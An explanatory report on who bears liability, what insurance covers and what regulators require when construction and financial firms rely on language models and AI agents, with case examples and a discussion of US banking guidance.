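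NEC4 and the JCT's 2024 Design and Build contract, from two contract families common in the UK, contained no AI clause when first published, in 2017 and 2024. The JCT contract holds the contractor's design to a standard of reasonable skill and care, and NEC4 offers the same standard as an option. Neither makes an exception for a designer who used software. Publishers issue amendments between editions, so firms that use NEC, JCT or the American ConsensusDocs forms should check the current text for an AI clause.

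Parties can add their own AI clause to a contract. Frantz Ward suggests that it cover whether anyone will use AI and for what, how people will verify the output, who pays for errors, who owns the results and how the terms fit the parties' insurance. The clause has to appear in every relevant agreement. If only the owner and architect sign one, a door subcontractor can still use an unapproved model to read the schedule.

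A badly written contract clause can also leave a firm with a loss its insurance won't cover. Professional liability policies generally cover negligence and exclude liability that a firm takes on only by contract. An architect who promises that "all AI-assisted documents will be free of errors" accepts a duty well above the normal standard of care. If a careful architect would have made the same mistake, the insurer can refuse to pay, and the architect has to cover the loss. A promise to check AI output as carefully as a junior colleague's work would carry less risk.

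### A wrong figure from a bank or adviser

Financial firms are liable for wrong figures in much the same way, usually with fewer parties involved. Suppose an investment adviser relies on a model and tells a client that selling a fund will trigger no tax, and the client then gets a $30,000 tax bill. The client can claim for negligence or breach of contract. In the US, advisers also have a fiduciary duty to act in the client's best interest, and the Investment Advisers Act voids contract terms that waive compliance with the Act. A small-print warning that "AI can make mistakes" is therefore unlikely to protect the adviser.

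Disclaimers work better between businesses. In *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1963), an advertising agency lost money after relying on a bank's favourable reference for one of the agency's clients. The House of Lords accepted that a bank could owe a duty of care to someone who wasn't its customer, but the bank won because it had given the reference "without responsibility". A bank that shares a model's market summary with a corporate client on similar terms might also escape liability.

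The amended covenant is different because it is part of a contract. If a bank's model misses the second amendment and the bank calls a default that never happened, the borrower can sue for breach of the credit agreement. The agreement defines what counts as a default, so the bank generally could not defend itself by showing that it had chosen a good model and checked it carefully.

### Firms that have already answered for AI errors

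In the best-known case in professional services, Deloitte Australia charged Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations about A$440,000 for a report on a welfare compliance system, delivered in 2025. Chris Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, found that it cited works that didn't exist. It also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte issued a corrected version disclosing that it had used OpenAI's GPT-4o, and agreed to refund the final instalment of its fee. The department said the report's substance and recommendations hadn't changed.

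The refund was a settlement, so no court decided whether Deloitte had been negligent. It shows that a client can get money back without proving that it acted on a false statement, because the client paid for careful work and didn't receive it. The report should have been level 2 work. Deloitte issued it under its own name, but an outside reader found the errors.

Courts and tribunals have been just as unwilling to let firms blame software. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), an airline's website chatbot told a customer that he could apply for a bereavement discount after travelling. The airline's policy, on another page of the same website, didn't allow this. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal in British Columbia rejected the argument, found negligent misrepresentation and ordered the airline to pay about C$812. The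 same reasoning would apply equally to a bank's chatbot that misstates a mortgage fee. Air Canada's chatbot is the simplest form of the level 4 case, a system that sends messages to customers without anyone reading them first.

In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. The judge penalised them because court rules make lawyers responsible for the accuracy of what they file, much as an engineer is responsible for a sealed drawing. He saw nothing inherently improper in using a reliable AI tool for assistance.

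Published cases about buildings seem rarer. Construction disputes often settle or go to private arbitration, and design errors can take years to surface. Clients' claims against US brokers mostly go to FINRA arbitrators, who usually don't explain their awards. A lack of reported cases is therefore weak evidence that models aren't causing losses.

### Which insurance policy would respond

Firms usually carry both general liability insurance, which covers bodily injury, property damage and certain other harms to third parties, and professional liability insurance, which covers claims that professional work was negligent. The architect who gave the wrong rating would claim under its professional policy, because general liability policies for design firms normally exclude professional services. If someone were hurt in a fire, the contractor would claim under its general liability policy.

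The contractor that itself ordered the wrong doors may have no insurance cover for the $120,000, whether or not it used AI. General liability policies usually don't pay to replace a contractor's own faulty work, and a standard professional policy for designers wouldn't cover a purchasing mistake. An AI exclusion would therefore make little difference for this common type of error.

The exclusions matter a great deal for injuries. The Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk, writes the standard policy wording that most US general liability insurers build on. In July 2025 it published optional forms that exclude generative AI, and insurers have been able to attach them to policies since January 2026. *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) gives Verisk's descriptions of the three main forms.

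| ISO form | What it excludes when it arises out of generative AI | What it could mean for the fire door |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury | The contractor may have no cover for people hurt in a fire |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only, such as libel | Nothing |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage under the separate cover for products and completed work | The contractor may have no cover for a fire after it has finished the building |

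The forms define generative AI broadly. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) describes the definition in CG 40 47 as any learning system or model trained on data that can create content or responses, including text, images and code. That would cover ChatGPT and might well cover a writing assistant built into a word processor.

The phrase "arising out of" broadens the exclusion further. US courts often read it as requiring only some causal connection, so AI need not be the main cause. Rosanes (2026) explains in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* that a contractor that used AI for one estimate on an otherwise conventional job could find a later claim excluded. The estimate would still have to contribute to the claim, so the exclusion shouldn't apply if a scaffold collapses because of a missing bolt, even if a model wrote the bid. Courts also tend to interpret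 unclear exclusions narrowly, and Lyons expects disputes over how far these ones reach.

As described, the exclusion doesn't depend on the level of use. A level 1 search that led an engineer to the wrong door rating could trigger it, and so could an agent's purchase order. Having a professional check the output in full makes an accident less likely, but may not restore cover if one happens anyway. The descriptions also don't limit the exclusion to AI that the policyholder used. If an architect's model produced the wrong rating and the contractor followed it in good faith, the contractor's insurer might argue that the injuries still arose out of generative AI. The contractor could then lose cover even if it didn't know the architect had used a model.

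### How common the exclusions are

Rosanes reports that Trades Coverage, which sells insurance to contractors, counted 4,078 state-level filing records for generative AI exclusions by 31 July 2026, across 49 states and the District of Columbia. Of these, 2,369 were already in force. There had been none in mid-2025. Almost all the records (3,955) involved types of insurance that contractors and small businesses commonly buy, including professional liability (errors and omissions) insurance.

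Trades Coverage profits when contractors worry about gaps in their policies, but the larger problem is that it counted regulatory filings rather than policies. Insurers file wording with state regulators before using it, and one company can file the same form in many states. A filing in force means that an insurer may attach the exclusion, but it doesn't show how many customers have it. *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026) relies on the same count, which doesn't support that headline. The article does name major insurers that had filed the ISO forms or their own equivalents by April, including Chubb, Travelers and AIG. Alana McMullin, an insurance lawyer whom Jergler interviewed, thinks wider use will follow the filings.

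Insurers have reason to be cautious. Lyons points out that AI can turn an isolated error into thousands of identical ones, and that insurers have little loss data on which to base prices. If an engineer misreads a door schedule, one building gets the wrong doors, but a fault in how a popular product reads tables could cause the same mistake on hundreds of projects, and the claims would arrive together.

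### Professional liability and new AI policies

The ISO forms apply to general liability, so whether an architect is covered for a design error depends on the wording of the architect's professional policy. These policies typically cover negligent acts, errors and omissions in professional services, whatever tools the professional used. An architect who relied on a model's 45-minute rating would probably be covered under a policy that doesn't mention AI. Frantz Ward is less sure, because insurers designed these policies around human error.

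Some professional liability insurers are starting to exclude AI. In 2025, the US insurer W. R. Berkley drew up an "absolute" AI exclusion for several types of policy, including errors and omissions. *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that exclusions are spreading through both errors and omissions and general liability policies, and that most clients haven't checked theirs. For a design firm, a professional liability exclusion would be more serious than the ISO forms, because professional liability insurance pays for its design errors. A firm should also take care when answering questions about AI on its insurance application, because an insurer may be able to cancel a policy or refuse a claim over a false answer.

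A few insurers now explicitly cover AI. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025, the start-up Armilla launched a policy, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that covers certain claims over AI errors. The *Financial Times* reported that the policy pays when a system performs worse than the insurer expected, for example if a chatbot's accuracy falls from 95% to 85%. One wrong fire rating from a model otherwise performing normally might not qualify. This kind of cover is better suited to level 3 use, where a firm relies on sample checks and so already needs to know its model's error rate.

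Contractors have fewer options. When ISO excluded cyber risks from general liability policies, businesses could already buy separate cyber insurance. Rosanes found no equivalent product for generative AI that was "admitted", meaning sold by a state-licensed insurer on terms filed with the regulator. Other insurers may offer specialist cover, but it usually lacks the protection of state guarantee funds, which pay claims when a licensed insurer fails. A contractor that uses AI should therefore ask its broker whether its policy contains any of these exclusions and how much removing them would cost.

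### Does existing law leave a gap?

Samsami reports that the European Construction Industry Federation (FIEC), which represents contractors, opposes new layers of liability if authorities enforce current law, firms document their use of AI, and human experts can audit and trace that use. FIEC has an interest in this position because its members would bear many of the new liabilities. The fire door example still mostly supports its view that existing law is enough. At levels 1 to 3, a person or firm chose to rely on the output, and ordinary contract and negligence law determines who pays.

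Existing law also covers some of what agents do. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, electronic agents can form a contract even if no person was aware of their actions. If a contractor's agent orders 40 doors with the wrong rating from a supplier's automated system, the contractor generally can't refuse to pay just because nobody approved the order.

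Ersoz and colleagues reviewed 69 studies, mostly about making building data usable by AI, and found none that dealt with who would be liable if an agent changed a building model or a schedule. They see this as a gap, but the review is limited evidence of one because researchers who study data formats have little reason to discuss negligence. Ersoz and colleagues also describe an agent with permanent access to several project systems as a "qualitatively new liability" in an industry whose data is often confidential.

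The law can assign the loss to whichever firm breached its duty, but proving which firm did so is harder. Suppose the architect's agent, while tidying a shared door schedule, changes a fire rating from 90 minutes to 45. The contractor's agent copies the new rating into a purchase order, and a third agent marks the doors as compliant. Eight months later an inspector rejects them. Someone then has to establish which agent changed the rating, what instructions it had and whether anyone should have noticed. If the system recorded only that "project admin" edited the file, the firms could spend more on experts than the doors cost.

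Agents are also hard to reconcile with responsible charge, because an engineer can't have directly controlled a change that nobody knew about. Sealing the resulting schedule could therefore breach licensing rules even if every figure in it is right. And if the contractor's general liability policy excludes generative AI, the contractor may clearly owe damages to an injured person but lack the money to pay them.

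FIEC's position therefore holds up well for levels 1 to 3. At level 4 it depends on FIEC's condition that people can trace what the AI did, which many projects may not meet. Contracts could solve much of this problem without new legislation. They could require that each agent work under its own account with a named person responsible for it, that every change be logged, and that a professional approve changes to safety-critical fields before they take effect. They could also make each firm liable for changes by its own agents, and state who pays when nobody can tell whose agent made the change.

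## Why do construction firms exchange PDFs when they hold structured models?

Architects usually design a building in software that can store each door's fire rating in a named field. They send the contractor PDF drawings, where a person or an LLM has to find the rating. Architects send PDFs partly because they could be liable for anything in the model that others rely on. Some contractors have also wanted drawings, even on projects meant to do without them.

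### What a PDF leaves out

A building information model (BIM) is a shared digital model of a built asset. Its elements, such as doors, beams or whole ventilation systems, carry data as well as geometry. According to AIA Contract Documents' *Digital Documents Guide*, this data can include an element's manufacturer, maintenance schedule or cost. Industry Foundation Classes (IFC) is the open format for exchanging these models between programs from different software companies.

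An IFC file contains typed objects and the relationships between them. The stair door from the earlier example would be an object of type "IfcDoor" with its own identifier. Other records link it to the opening it fills, the wall around that opening and the storey it stands on. The standard door properties include a field for the fire rating. Software can therefore list every ground-floor door not rated at 90 minutes, without interpreting a drawing.

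| Information | In the IFC file | On the PDF drawings |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | One identifier for the door | A tag such as D-014 on the plan, repeated in a schedule on another sheet |
| Relations | Recorded links to the opening, wall and storey | The reader infers them from the position of the symbol |
| Properties | Named fields, including ones the designer never printed | Whatever fits in the schedule or a note |
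| Dimensions | Software can calculate any distance from the geometry | Only those the designer wrote down; many drawings forbid readers to measure the rest |

How much information a PDF loses also depends on how the firm makes it. A direct export usually keeps its text searchable, while a scan is only a picture. *Digital As-Builting as an Integral Part of Digital Delivery*, the US Federal Highway Administration's 2024 case study of Iowa's transport department, calls document exchange "electronic" rather than "digital" because someone still has to extract the information and enter it into the next system.

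IFC also has problems. The designer may have left the fire rating blank. Ersoz and colleagues note that a reliable exchange depends on how well the software exports the file and on an agreed definition of what the file should contain. In ENR's *Bridge Conference Highlights Digital Delivery, Connecting Communities*, a consultant for Pennsylvania's transport department recalled a bridge model that at first looked "visually off".

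### Why a sealed drawing is safer for the designer

Engineers and architects seal a drawing by adding their stamp, signature and usually the date. On a PDF, a digital signature also lets the recipient detect later changes. The professional is responsible for what is on the sheet, which is limited enough for them to check.

A model contains far more information than a PDF, so an architect who seals it is responsible for more. Suppose a building has 600 doors and the PDF door schedule has eight columns, which makes 4,800 entries. If each door in the model has 40 fields, the architect who seals the model is responsible for 24,000 entries, and the software may have filled many of them with default values. AIA Contract Documents' *The Risks of Model Sharing* warns that a model can convey information its author doesn't intend.

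Models also keep changing. Under A201, the AIA's general conditions, the owner and contractor can change their contract only through a formal modification, such as a change order. The *Digital Documents Guide* points out that designers may make hundreds or thousands of changes to a model in a day, so nobody could issue a modification for each one. The contractor also can't build to requirements that change while it is working.

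Design teams therefore commonly produce 2D drawings from the model and, if they share the model at all, attach a disclaimer. A contractor that wants a model it can rely on may have to build its own from the drawings. The guide calls this "arguably inefficient", but also reports the worry that someone could rely on a model for a purpose its author never knew about.

### How contracts limit reliance on a model

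Section 1.8 of AIA A201 (2017) makes it safer to follow the drawings than the model. Anyone who uses or relies on a model without agreed protocols does so at their "sole risk", and the people who created it aren't liable. If a contractor orders 40 doors with the 45-minute fire rating shown in the architect's model, but the contract documents require 90 minutes, the contractor pays for the replacements. The clause applies to owners too, but a legal note on JD Supra concludes that it puts significant risk on the contractor.

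The 2017 clause in A201 required the parties to set out their protocols in two AIA forms. E203 was a contract exhibit covering models and other digital data, and G202 recorded the detailed modelling rules. AIA Contract Documents retired both on 31 July 2024, replaced them with a set published in 2022 and removed references to them from its other forms, according to its *References to retired BIM documents* (2024). A firm that reuses an old copy of A201 could therefore sign a contract that requires forms it can no longer get.

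One of the replacements, E201, assigns each part of a model to one of three tiers:

- **Tier One:** The author may share it, but others rely on it at their sole risk.
- **Tier Two:** Others may rely on it for agreed uses, but it can't be a contract document.
- **Tier Three:** Others may rely on it for agreed uses, and the owner and contractor may make one saved version a contract document.

Saving a fixed version lets designers keep changing the model while the contractor builds from the version in the contract. The parties also record each element's level of development, which indicates how exact the element is and how far others may rely on it. Anything they forget to assign falls into Tier One, so by default nobody else can safely rely on the model.

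British designers have used disclaimers to similar effect. In *Disclaimer*, the construction lawyer Hallam describes tender documents that required the contractor to use BIM but declared the client's own models "for information only" and gave the 2D drawings precedence. Hallam asked an online BIM forum why this happened. Several designers replied that they often supplied models nobody had contracted for, and feared others would misuse them. Most respondents thought clients weren't agreeing the permitted uses at the start, though doing so would have made many of the disclaimers unnecessary.

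The legal risk may be smaller than designers fear. King's College London's *Enabling BIM Through Procurement and Contracts* (2016) argues that using BIM shouldn't by itself raise a consultant's duty above reasonable skill and care. None of the 40 practitioners interviewed reported needing extra exclusions of liability because of BIM, although people at a related workshop and conference were worried about it. The interviewees were leading BIM users, so they were probably more comfortable with models than most designers. The report adds that liability could still grow, because designers who can see more of each other's data are more likely to notice, or be expected to notice, that an earlier design needs review.

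### Engineers who had to sign the model

Management at a large company in Quebec told engineers to sign 3D digital mock-ups instead of 2D drawings, and the engineers hesitated. *Practitioners’ Concerns about Their Liability toward BIM Collaborative Digital Mockups* (Hochscheid, Falardeau and colleagues, 2023) examines why. About 20 people at the company met the criteria for the study, and seven took part. Two gave preliminary interviews and five gave interviews of 45 to 80 minutes, followed by a further round about the amount of information in a mock-up.

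The engineers doubted that a signed mock-up had any official standing. One said that Quebec law required signed 2D drawings before construction could start, and some saw no point in signing something that wasn't an official deliverable. They also disagreed about whether the individual engineer would be solely liable for an error or the company would share responsibility. One expected claimants to pursue both, since the company was the one able to pay.

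Engineers also worried about signing for things they hadn't checked. Specialist modellers usually built the mock-ups, and one participant said engineers often "do not even touch the model". Yet the engineers were liable for work done under their supervision, so this is also a problem of responsible charge. Another participant attributed engineers' discomfort to the "infinity of views" in a model. A 2D drawing shows only one view, and the engineer can check all of it.

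Some of the geometry in the 3D models had no engineering decision behind it. An engineer might design two cross sections of a structure and leave the space between them undefined. A 2D drawing can leave that space blank, but in a 3D model a technician has to draw something there, and other people can't tell that no engineer designed it. Engineers also wanted to be sure that nobody could alter a model after they had sealed it.

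The engineers were fairly clear about who was responsible for each part of the design, because the company formally divided the work, but much less clear about who was responsible for each piece of data in the shared model. Hochscheid and colleagues argue that professional rules and company policy should separate liability for the design, the integrity of the model and the software environment. Participants suggested a simpler remedy that comes close to going back to drawings, which was to extract limited views from the model and sign only what those views showed.

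Two participants said that roles hadn't changed, and none questioned the usefulness of 3D models during design. Two aeronautics experts consulted for the study preferred signing 2D documents to signing a 3D model, even though their industry has used digital mock-ups for longer. The engineers' reluctance therefore probably isn't just due to inexperience.

The study is better evidence of how liability could put engineers off than of how often it does. It covered seven volunteers at one company with an unusual mix of construction and manufacturing software, and only three of them signed mock-ups as part of their job. The interviews were in French, which uses the same word for legal liability and responsibility for a task, so some answers are ambiguous. Hochscheid and colleagues say their findings don't generalise.

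### Projects where the model is the contract

US transport departments have started to make the model itself binding. The American Council of Engineering Companies' *Position Paper on Digital Delivery in Engineering* (2024) defines "model as the legal document" as an arrangement in which a model is the primary construction contract document. By 2023, at least nine states had started or completed pilots, according to Mitchell, Steen and Sharp (2023).

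Iowa's transportation department replaced traditional contract drawings with a 3D model for one bridge at the I-80/I-380 interchange in 2018. For two other bridges there, it supplied 2D plans and gave contractors the models for information only. For its next pilot, a seven-mile road expansion on US 30 that began in 2021, it supplied the model along with PDFs of the plan and profile sheets, which the contractor said it needed.

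Texas completed its first such project in September 2025, on about 0.3 miles of road. TxDOT's *January 2026 Digital Delivery Newsletter* (2026) reports that the department still gave contractors reduced sets of drawings "as a courtesy". During design, only one reviewer fully engaged with the model-review platform, so the team switched to a session in Bluebeam, a program for marking up PDFs. The contractor also received two versions of the model, one of which had gaps in its lines closed by hand. If the versions differ, the parties could dispute which one governs.

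All 25 Texas districts have since proposed pilot projects, which must go out to contractors by the end of 2027. On other projects that involve road alignments or cross sections, the department now requires design teams to submit models for information only. Pennsylvania has let its first fully model-based contract, and Iowa is now assessing whether an IFC-based model can be the legal document, according to *Iowa DOT CMB (3D Digital Delivery)* (Wilkinson, 2025). Most of these efforts are still pilots, but they show that a public client can make a model binding.

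Iowa's bridge project shared its model by controlling the liability. A special contract provision from the department let the engineer seal the model. Designers removed irrelevant and duplicate data that the software displayed by default, which left less for others to misread. During construction, a consultant updated the model, and the engineer of record had to approve any design change. The contractor bought viewing software after a free viewer proved too limited.

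ACEC, which represents engineering firms, also sets conditions for using models. It wants clients to state which deliverables are contractual, what each model is for and how accurate it has to be. The conditions also include a systematic way for engineers to check models, open data standards, fair payment for the extra work and protection for the engineer's stamp as AI tools arrive. ACEC has a commercial interest in the payment terms, but its other conditions address the same worries as those of the Quebec engineers.

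The National Academies' *Digital Model–Based Project Development and Delivery* (2025) found that formal quality reviews had stayed on paper or PDF even as more states released binding models. Managers responsible for quality may not know how to work in 3D, and there was no published standard procedure for documenting a model review. An engineer accused of negligence would find it easier to prove that they had checked a set of marked-up sheets than a model.

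The approach may also spread more slowly to buildings. A state transport department can impose one standard on its many projects, and it maintains its roads and bridges for decades, so it benefits from keeping the data. A developer who sells an office block on completion has less reason to pay for a model that engineers are willing to seal.

### Habit, cost and deliberate vagueness

Liability seems to be the main reason models aren't binding, and habit alone would hardly explain why designers add disclaimers to the models they share. Habit, cost and site practice better explain why people keep asking for drawings. Even with a binding model, the contractor on US 30 wanted drawings, and Texas supplied them. Some of this demand may fade, because contractors on pilot projects are new to working from a binding model.

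Ordinary practical problems make models hard to use and share. In Iowa, field inspectors struggled to navigate the software and needed several programs to find information, and licensing made it hard to share detailed models. In Texas, security rules prevented the transport department and its contractor from using a common data platform. By contrast, a PDF opens on almost any phone, and anyone can print it. California's transport department concluded at a summit it held in 2026 that many of the main barriers were organisational, including uneven training, limited hardware and uncertainty about roles (Caltrans, 2026).

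These obstacles also make the liability problem worse. An engineer who can't navigate a model can't check it properly, so they have good reason not to seal it. Training could therefore reduce the fear of liability without any change in the law.

Drawings also let designers deliberately leave details open. A201 requires the contractor to do work that is "reasonably inferable" from the documents, so the architect doesn't have to draw every bracket. Mitchell and colleagues explain that road plans have traditionally shown cross sections every 50 or 100 feet and left contractors to interpret the ground between them. Leaving details open saves design time and lets the contractor choose a method that suits its equipment, but the contractor may have to pay for details the designer didn't work out.

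This kind of vagueness is harder in a model. Suppose an engineer wants a water pipe to run somewhere above a corridor ceiling. On a drawing, they can draw a line, mark it as diagrammatic and leave the contractor to find a route around the beams. In a model, the pipe needs an exact position, perhaps 2.74 metres above the floor. If that position is binding and a beam is in the way, the contractor has a better argument for charging extra to move the pipe. The engineer can preserve the flexibility by labelling the pipe with a low level of development, but this works only if everyone reads the label.

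The evidence that designers choose PDFs to stay vague is indirect. The contract wording and road plans show that vagueness is normal and useful, but designers may use PDFs just because they are the usual format. More precise models can also benefit everyone. Mitchell and colleagues report research in which BIM and digital delivery saved about 15% in change orders, though they work for HDR, the engineering firm that did the research and sells this kind of work.

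### What this means for an LLM

An LLM often receives the least structured version of the design, because that is the version the firm was given and can rely on. Ersoz and colleagues used their own judgement of common practice to rate how ready different sources are for use by agents. They rated BIM and IFC models high for machine-readability and contracts low, but for version control and provenance they rated contracts high and models only moderate. These ratings suggest that a firm often has to choose between data that is easy to query and a document whose status is clear.

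Giving the LLM the structured model helps it find the right field, but the answer may still be wrong under the contract. A query could correctly return a 60-minute fire rating from a Tier One model when a sealed drawing requires 90. The structured model may also lack the written specification and the latest addendum. If the LLM works from PDFs instead, it may misread the drawing.

Dimensions that an engineer deliberately leaves vague cause trouble in both formats. If asked for the height of the water pipe, an LLM working from the drawing might invent a figure that the engineer never chose. An LLM working from the building model could accurately report 2.74 metres without indicating that this was a placeholder. Software should therefore pass on the element's level of development along with its dimensions.

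At level 1, a contractor can use an information-only model to locate doors and then read the sealed documents. At level 2, the named professional has to check the output against those documents, because checking it against the model would only confirm that the LLM had copied the field correctly. Sample checks at level 3 will also miss errors in the model if staff compare the output with the model. At level 4, if an agent uses a Tier One model to order doors, the contractor bears the full risk of a mismatch between the model and the documents.

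Firms could reduce this problem by agreeing at the start that software may query the model for specified purposes, and which version and fields it may rely on. Tier Two would often be enough, since the model can be useful without replacing the drawings. An LLM could then take the rating from the model, compare it with the sealed schedule and send any difference to the architect.

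## What do regulators require of a firm that uses a language model?

A US bank doesn't need a regulator's permission to use an LLM, and no binding federal banking rule deals with LLMs specifically. The bank still has to satisfy examiners that it controls the risks, and laws on lending and record-keeping apply as they do to any other tool. The EU has stricter rules for a short list of uses, which includes scoring a person's credit but not checking a beam's strength. Construction regulators mostly leave the choice of tools to the professional who signs the work.

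### How banks control ordinary models

Banks have long used statistical models to estimate, for example, the chance that a borrower will default. In 2011, the Federal Reserve described how banks should manage the risk of errors in these models, in a letter known as SR 11-7. It replaced that letter on 17 April 2026 with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2. It issued the new guidance jointly with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises many state-chartered banks.

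The old and new versions describe much the same process. Suppose a bank builds a model that estimates default risk for small businesses. The bank lists the model in an inventory, along with its purpose and what could go wrong. Before anyone uses the model, validators assess its conceptual soundness, meaning whether its design, assumptions and data suit its purpose. Outcomes analysis then compares its predictions with what happened. If the model gave 1,000 borrowers a 2% chance of default each, about 20 should default, and 60 defaults would point to a fault. The bank keeps monitoring the model as its customers and the economy change.

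Throughout, the bank needs what the agencies call "effective challenge", which means criticism of the model by people who understand it, don't depend on its success, and have enough standing to get it changed.

### Why a bought LLM fits this process badly

A model that predicts loan defaults does one job, but a single LLM might read credit agreements, draft customer emails and write code for the same bank. The bank could judge little about the risk from an inventory entry that only named the LLM, so it has to list each use separately. It may not know about every use, because software suppliers add LLM features to products the bank already has.

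Conceptual soundness is even harder to evaluate, because the developer of a closed model usually won't show a bank its training data or parameters. An open-weight model comes with its parameters, but a validator can't tell from billions of numbers whether the model's output will reflect an amendment to a covenant. The Federal Reserve accepts that for some models, measuring interpretability or comparing results with other models is more practical than evaluating the theory. It also accepts that vendors may withhold code and data, but it still wants banks to understand how the models they buy work and perform.

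For outcomes analysis, the bank needs something to compare the model's output with. It can check a default prediction against whether the borrower later defaults, but no later event will show whether a summary of a loan file was right. Covenant extraction is easier to test because the signed agreement contains the answer, so staff can read a sample of agreements and build an answer key.

Staff have to check a large sample to show that a model's error rate is low. If they check 300 randomly chosen covenants and find no errors, they can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%, because a model with a 1% error rate would make no mistakes in 300 independent checks only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 checks without an error, which is more than the number of agreements at a bank with 1,000 loans.

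To monitor an LLM, a bank needs to know when the model has changed, but the supplier can update it or withdraw an old version on its own schedule. The same question can also produce different answers on different days. A bank can ask for a fixed version and rerun the same tests after every update, but each round of testing costs money.

Effective challenge is weaker because the supplier employs the people who know most about the model's design. The bank's own validators can still challenge how the bank uses the model. For example, they can test it on agreements with three conflicting amendments and block its use if it fails.

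### Footnote 3

Footnote 3 of the Federal Reserve's SR 26-2 excludes generative and agentic AI from its scope as "novel and rapidly evolving", so a bank that doesn't validate its LLMs isn't departing from SR 26-2. An LLM that summarises a credit agreement would be a doubtful fit anyway, because SR 26-2 defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into "quantitative estimates". Under the same footnote, the bank's own risk management is responsible for deciding what controls generative and agentic AI tools need.

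The guidance doesn't cover LLMs, but banks that use them still have a duty to operate safely. That duty is vague, and banks have to work out the details themselves.

The exclusion also matters less than it first appears, because SR 26-2 sets no enforceable standards even for the models it covers. It is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and the agencies promise not to criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or an unsafe or unsound practice.

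Some LLM output will come under the guidance indirectly. Suppose an LLM extracts each borrower's debt ratio and a conventional model uses the ratios to predict defaults. The conventional model is in scope, and testing it includes checking the quality of its inputs. Validators would therefore have to check the ratios the LLM extracted, even though footnote 3 excludes the LLM itself.

When it announced the guidance, the OCC (2026) said the three agencies would "in the near future" ask for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. As of early December 2026, more than seven months later, they don't appear to have published that request. According to Pape (2026), in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*, state attorneys general have meanwhile asked Congress to go in the opposite direction from the agencies, which have spent the year placing AI agents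 outside their guidance.

### The OCC's "Super Intelligence" framework

The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), dated 4 November, partly fills the gap. It gives examiners a framework for reviewing how banks use AI in everyday business, including credit decisions, payments and customer service. Following the wording of a recent executive order, the OCC uses "super intelligence", or SI, for the technologies that federal law calls artificial intelligence, together with their "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities". Since SR 26-2 already covers older kinds of AI, the framework mostly concerns generative AI and agents.

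The framework includes an illustrative method for sorting uses into risk tiers. The tier can depend on what happens if the system fails, how much agency the bank gives it and how closely people oversee it, while technical sophistication matters less. For example, the OCC says a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with internal drafts.

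Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) lists further factors, including whether a decision can be reversed, how sensitive the data is and what the system has permission to do. By these criteria, a tool that finds covenants for an analyst would rank low. An agent that sends a borrower a default notice would rank much higher because the bank can't easily take the notice back.

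The OCC distinguishes two kinds of human control:

- **Human-in-the-loop:** a person reviews and approves an output or action before it takes effect.
- **Human-on-the-loop:** a person actively monitors the system and has the authority and practical ability to intervene.

Level 2 use, where a named professional checks everything, is human-in-the-loop. A closely watched level 4 agent is human-on-the-loop, provided the person watching can stop it in time. Level 3 fits neither term well. If staff check 50 of 1,000 extracted covenants, nobody has approved the other 950, and someone who reviews a sample at the end of the week isn't actively monitoring. A later section covers whether people catch errors under either arrangement.

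The framework also suggests a better inventory than a list of model names. As Morrison Foerster describe it, a bank may record each system's intended and excluded uses, who can start it, which data it can reach, what it can do and when a person must step in. The bank may revisit the record after any material change. For the covenant tool, the entry might say that the tool can read signed agreements and fill in draft fields, but cannot write to the risk system.

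The OCC, a bank regulator, used AI at level 2 to help prepare the framework, and it discloses that a human reviewed, edited and approved the content.

The OCC's framework for examiners doesn't bind banks, and banks don't have to assess themselves against it, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). Under the framework, examiners shouldn't treat AI as a separate category of risk, and a bank needn't define a separate risk appetite for it. But banks typically comply closely with such guidance, according to Schroeder's *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners* (2026). Compliance officers will probably prepare answers to the questions they know examiners may ask.

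Banks may face less regulatory risk from incomplete documentation than they used to. The OCC and the FDIC have issued a joint rule on unsafe or unsound practices. In the announcement, reprinted in Compliance Alliance's *OCC Acts to Improve Transparency and Consistency to Bank Enforcement*, OCC head Jonathan Gould said examiners should put material financial risks and substantive violations of law ahead of concerns about process and documentation. Under this rule, a bank probably has little to fear over a poorly documented search tool, but an agent that misdirects payments could still pose a material financial risk.

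### What examiners ask

State supervisors acted before the OCC did. In September 2026, the Conference of State Bank Supervisors, their umbrella group, published a guide for inspecting AI, with questions, documents and risk tiers for examiners to use (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). The guide explicitly covers generative AI (PYMNTS, 2026, *State Regulators Give Banks an AI Exam Playbook as Federal Gap Persists*).

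State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks. Most of these banks are small and fall well below the $30 billion mark in SR 26-2, so the state guide may be the most specific AI guidance many of them have. The guide is also relevant to financial technology companies and other nonbank lenders. By November, AI had become part of routine state supervision, with clearer expectations for how firms document their use of it (PYMNTS, *State Financial Regulators Bring AI Into the Examination Process*, 2026).

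A community bank with no model validators could use the guide as a checklist before it buys anything, but it would still need someone who can judge the vendor's answers.

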